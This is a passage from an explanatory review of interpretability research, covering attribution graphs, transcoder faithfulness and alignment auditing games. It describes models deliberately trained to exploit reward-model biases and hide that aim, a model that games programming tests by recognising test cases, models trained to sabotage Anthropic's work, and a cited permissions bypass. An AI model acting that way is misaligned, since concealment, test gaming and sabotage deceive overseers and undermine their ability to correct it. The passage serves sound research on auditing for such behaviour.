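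### Missing attention and unexplained errors

Ameisen and colleagues published three prompts on which the graphs missed the important part of the computation. In the first, a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". Haiku supplies "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" without showing why the model drew on that word. When asked to choose the year in which World War II ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945, and the graph connects the answer to the letter B but not to what made B correct. Neither graph shows how the attention patterns arose, because the method takes them as given.

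The third prompt, written in scrambled letters and capitals, asks for a macro that searches for passwords. Haiku refuses, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the team couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The error nodes at least make this failure visible in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues caution that using these methods and finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

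Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the first two cases. An attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, computes a score for each pair of tokens. If the stream at each token is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and errors:

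score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ (strength of i at the current token) × (strength of j at the earlier token) × (weight for the pair)

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important attention heads responded partly to a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the team turned this feature down only where those heads compute their attention scores, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option. Shifting these features to the wrong options supported this explanation, but much of how the model recognised 1945 as correct remained hidden in error nodes.

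In the "Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of the heads, probably because other heads compensated for the change. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't altering, they had to alter fewer than half as many. The earlier experiments in *Circuit Tracing* froze all attention patterns, so they may overstate the effect the same changes would have if attention patterns could adjust.

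The new method replaces transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so steps through the MLP layers are no longer linear and an explanation may apply only to the exact prompt. OpenMOSS, another research group, kept transcoders and added trained features for attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers these graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

### Known mechanisms as a test

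To compare a transcoder with a known mechanism, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, went back to a toy network. It computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned almost exactly these two parts for each input. Olah then made one input, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responded specifically to p and reproduced the network's output for it. Training favoured this feature because using one feature for p is sparser than using three, although the original network processes p like any other input.

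A perturbation exposes the difference. In the original, a small change to x₁ affects only y₁. The extra feature responds to the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and writes to all three outputs, so the same change also moves y₂ and y₃. The table of all such sensitivities is called the Jacobian, and Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's:

penalty = ‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²

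This removed the extra feature, though some others remained slightly rotated. Olah presents the work as very preliminary and warns that a perfect match may be undesirable in real models, where superposition adds sensitivities that don't reflect meaningful features.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is another toy study. It examines the cross-layer design itself, using a small logical network with a known mechanism. The transcoder could replace a chain of steps with several direct connections that gave the same output.

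The sparsity penalty in *Circuit Tracing* helps explain the incentive to reuse early features. It depends on a feature's strength multiplied by the length of all its writing directions joined into one list. If a feature writes to four layers with directions of length 1, the combined length is √4 = 2. Four separate features of the same strength, each with one direction of length 1, would have a total of 4, before a further function that flattens large values. Reusing an early feature therefore adds less to the penalty than representing each later step separately.

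Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a related problem on a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country. Transcoders that each write to only one layer gave a graph with a long chain of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version collapsed that chain into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but may hide real steps. Because the bias is towards leaving steps out, it gives more reason to doubt the Dallas graph's shortcut from Dallas to Austin than its Texas step. The ICML paper also reports preliminary cases in language models where the two kinds of transcoder suggest sharply different mechanisms, though it is hard to tell which is right when the true mechanism is unknown.

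### Replications and other units

The company Goodfire tried the method on a real model with a partly known mechanism. Earlier researchers had found neurons in GPT-2 Small that help it complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a transcoder that matched 59% of the model's tokens recovered relevant features, including several that promote larger numbers. But one of the most influential features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, and another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11. The known neurons implement the comparison more cleanly. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt and suggests that combining features from several prompts might give a closer match.

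Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reported in August 2025 that the Texas step also appears in graphs of Google's Gemma-2-2B. They also describe a limitation in the addition example, where the graphs show separate lookup features that may reproduce the right answers while breaking up the underlying structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models instead arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Changing the last digit without changing the tens digit doesn't settle which description is better.

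Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced a model's own neurons instead of learned features. This left no reconstruction error, and they tested the results in the original model. On a subject-verb agreement task, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were nearly sufficient. The model largely kept its preference for the correct verb when all the other neurons were held at their average values. Holding those 200 at their averages instead largely removed the preference.

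This challenges the usual reason for learning features, though it doesn't show that neurons are equally easy to interpret. In Ameisen and colleagues' automated tests, transcoder features were substantially more interpretable than neurons. Arora and colleagues also repeated the state-capital example in an instruction-trained version of Llama. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. Because Llama is a different model, this result can't confirm the graph of Haiku, but it shows that researchers can find such an intermediate step without a transcoder.

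## Searching for an objective that was deliberately trained in

The perturbation experiments tested explanations that researchers had already worked out. A harder test is whether interpretability helps people discover something they don't know about a model. Someone else has to know the answer to check what they find. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues therefore trained a hidden objective into a language model and had four teams of researchers look for it. They call this an auditing game. Anthropic's Alignment Science and Interpretability groups ran the project together, and some of the methods the teams used didn't involve interpretability.

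### Making a model with a known objective

Chatbot developers commonly use a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers during training. Reward models are imperfect, so a chatbot can learn to produce whatever they overrate. Marks and colleagues set out to train a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue this as a general aim and to conceal that it was doing so.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the original training method and repeats it with a different model. Marks and colleagues first trained Haiku on synthetic documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, attributed to a fictional Oxford study. In these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and penalise health advice that tells people to see a doctor. The researchers then used example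 answers and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit most of the biases, and trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The secrecy fits the objective, because one of the invented biases is against answers that admit to flaws in this kind of training.

Five biases appeared in the documents but not in the later training. Lindsey and colleagues report that the model became more likely to act on them anyway. For example, the documents mention a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself, and the model began to add such verses.

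Haiku also began to act on new biases that appeared only in the prompt. In this test, a news article attributed a preference, such as a liking for bullet points, either to a reward model or to another source, such as an academic reviewer. A model that follows any preference it reads about would treat the two alike. During training, Haiku's tendency to favour the reward model's preferences over other sources' grew by 11 percentage points.

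This evidence makes it possible to judge the teams' answers against the objective. If the model had only learned dozens of separate habits, a team that reported a fondness for chocolate would have been as correct as one that reported an aim to please reward models.

The same training recipe doesn't always produce the general aim. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B, training on pairs of better and worse answers increased exploitation of the five held-out biases, but training only on good examples reduced it. Their final model also showed only a small preference for reward models in the news-article test, within the margin of error.

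### The blind game

The four teams knew neither the objective nor how the model had acquired it. Three of them found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of the training data. All three had the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could only query the model through an API. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team lacked the weights and data, so the effect of access can't be separated from differences in skill or luck.

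Using the sparse autoencoder, the auditors first looked at the features active on the token that opens the assistant's turn, just before the model starts to answer. According to a summary by the United Nations University, unusual activity associated with exploiting the biases then helped them trace the behaviour to the training documents about those biases. Anthropic had also trained the autoencoder on these documents, so it had a good chance of learning a feature for their subject.

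Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried a similar search on their Llama model with an autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. They summed each feature's activity on the opening token across the prompts in a training set and examined the 20 most active features. One was active where the model wrote a number with unnecessary decimals, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote, and also on the documents about the biases. That the same feature was active for such different habits is a good clue that they have a common cause.

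However, in the original Llama this feature was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so an ordinary label would not have pointed to reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues also knew the objective before they looked for it, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

### How much credit interpretability deserves

After the game, Marks and colleagues compared auditing techniques without the blinding. Two techniques relied on the model having learned to be secretive specifically as the assistant. When the researchers had it write the user's next message instead, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the biases. The rate was 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely. Even 1.2% could be enough for an auditor who draws thousands of samples and recognises the relevant ones. Neither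 technique worked on the Llama version after it was trained not to confess, so their success depends on how thoroughly a model has learned to be secretive.

Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, competes more directly with the autoencoder. It worked well on the training data without using the model's activations. This was one of the results that lowered Sam Marks's estimate of how often interpretability beats simpler methods, as Marks said in an online discussion in 2025. Marks thought training data had turned out to be easier to understand without interpretability than expected.

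Both methods had an advantage in the game because the training data contained documents that describe the biases outright. If a model developed the same aim by itself during reinforcement learning, there might be no such documents for a search of the data to find. Features might still help, but the game can't show whether they would, because the autoencoder method led to the same documents.

### Tracing the objective inside the model

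Lindsey and colleagues studied the same Haiku model with attribution graphs. They trained a transcoder with 10 million features on pretraining text, which included the synthetic documents but no conversations. One feature was active almost only on passages about the fictional study or its biases. Yet when the team gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as conversations with an assistant, the feature was active on all 100. Without that format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem. Five related features showed the same pattern, though one was active in only 19% of the conversations.

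The transcoder's training text contained no conversations, so the link between the biases and the assistant's role must come from the model's activations. The link is surprising because one might have expected a feature for reward-model biases to become active only where there was a bias to exploit.

The team then suppressed the bias features on three prompts:

| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Before | After |
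|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advice to call 911, after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Encouragement to vote, after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming chocolate as the best soup ingredient | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

Suppressing features that are active in every conversation could disrupt the model more generally, but "vegetables" is a sensible answer rather than a sign of damage. The two untrained behaviours matter most because the same features support them, and the model could only have inferred them from the documents.

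In the chocolate graph, most of the support for "chocolate" came from ordinary cooking features that bypassed the bias features. Training had apparently taught the model both a general aim of pleasing reward models and a direct habit of mentioning chocolate, so the aim only partly explains that answer. Lindsey and colleagues knew the objective throughout, so their graphs help explain it but don't show that an auditor could have discovered it this way.

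### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders could compete with simple methods on a practical task. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations of a Gemma 2 model, then tested them on different datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards). A linear probe, which classifies a request by a weighted sum of the activations, was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar data. Classifiers built from a few autoencoder features did nearly as well as the probe on familiar data but fell further behind on unfamiliar data. The team had expected these classifiers to generalize better than the probe, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

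The autoencoders did help find one such accident. A feature for question marks separated the harmless requests from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also identify misleading patterns like this.

The DeepMind team concluded that research on improving sparse autoencoders deserved less priority. Marks replied that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task, so the result was weak evidence about autoencoders in particular. The DeepMind researchers had become unsure about this themselves. They also thought sparse autoencoders still looked promising for debugging mysterious model behaviour, and gave the auditing game as an example.

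The two results are compatible. Researchers can train a probe for harmful requests only after they have thought of harmful requests and collected examples, whereas the auditors had to come up with the hypothesis themselves. It remains unclear whether features are better at suggesting hypotheses than methods that take fewer resources, and a game with four teams is far too small to settle that.

### Repeating the game with AI agents

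People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Agents built on language models can start afresh each time, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave them the same Haiku model to audit. The investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features. It found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to get stuck on an early idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

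Bricken, Wang and colleagues found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. This is better evidence for interpretability than the human game provided, because it comes from repeated attempts. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may overstate the agents' ability. The agents sometimes failed in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, and tools that help them may not help a human auditor as much.

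One model with one objective is a narrow test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was correct.

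| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, in bulk | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Answers with the opening words supplied, in bulk | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Answers steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

"In bulk" means a helper model wrote many varied prompts and the agent received all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

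Tools that use the model's activations did less well. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model, though they helped in particular cases. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. With each of two bulk methods, it succeeded in 15.

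Some of the failures came from the agent rather than the features. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The autoencoder returned features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. An earlier account of *AuditBench* calls this a "tool-to-agent gap", where a tool can supply the right evidence without improving the investigation. A more capable investigator might close some of the gap.

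The results from *AuditBench* and the earlier agents seem to conflict on how useful interpretability is, but the test conditions differed. The *AuditBench* agents had no access to training data, and their autoencoder was trained on the ordinary Llama model. In the original game, the autoencoder was trained on data that included the documents, and the auditors could look those documents up. Autoencoders may be much more useful when auditors can trace a feature back to the text that explains it.

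The benchmark also suggests that the original objective was relatively easy to find. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with document-trained models that had the weaker protection against confession, but on only 22.2% with conversation-trained models that had the stronger protection. Marks and colleagues had trained their model on documents, though they gave it other training afterwards. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues add that narrow training like this changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, whereas an objective that arises by itself may be more diffuse. But developers don't normally train a model to hide its objective, so a natural one might be easier to draw out in conversation. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour is most like behaviour that arises by itself.

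### Audits before release

Anthropic now uses auditing agents to help audit new Claude models before release, when there is no known list of problems to check the findings against. Bricken, Wang and colleagues report that in the 2025 audit of the Claude 4 models, the agents found several of the behaviours that Anthropic then described in the system card, the report it publishes with a new model.

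Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lightweight version of this process on five models. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work and left the other two benign. A human auditor, working from an automated agent's transcripts and reports, identified all five correctly within two hours. The benign models are useful because they let the test measure false alarms, which a game with a single guilty model can't do. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur, and the auditor caught the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts. However, the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and the audit examined their behaviour rather than their activations, so it provides little evidence about interpretability.

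Karvonen, Ong and colleagues published a more relevant check, *Would This Change Your Answer?*, in August 2026. They collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a coding error apparently caused by misleading parameter names. They then edited the prompt, for example by renaming the parameters, and sampled 30 new answers to see whether the behaviour changed. This measured the effect of a specific edit, though the full explanation for the behaviour remained unknown.

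Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict the effect of each edit, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools for reading activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described activations in words. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved Claude's predictions here. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with two target models and three families of predictor. The tools usually detected both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but these were already visible in the transcript, and the tools almost never indicated that one led to the other.

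This is relevant to system cards, where Anthropic uses similar tools. Karvonen and colleagues quote a recent claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it thought the bypass illegitimate, and reading its activations gives limited evidence that it would have.

Karvonen and colleagues still defend the tools. The behaviours in system cards tend to be more sophisticated than those in their test, and the model may represent them more clearly. Detecting that a model represents concealment, or that it recognises a test, can also be useful even if the effect on its behaviour is unknown. But they advise treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until researchers have changed the prompt or the activations and observed the result. They also note that most case studies in system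 cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.
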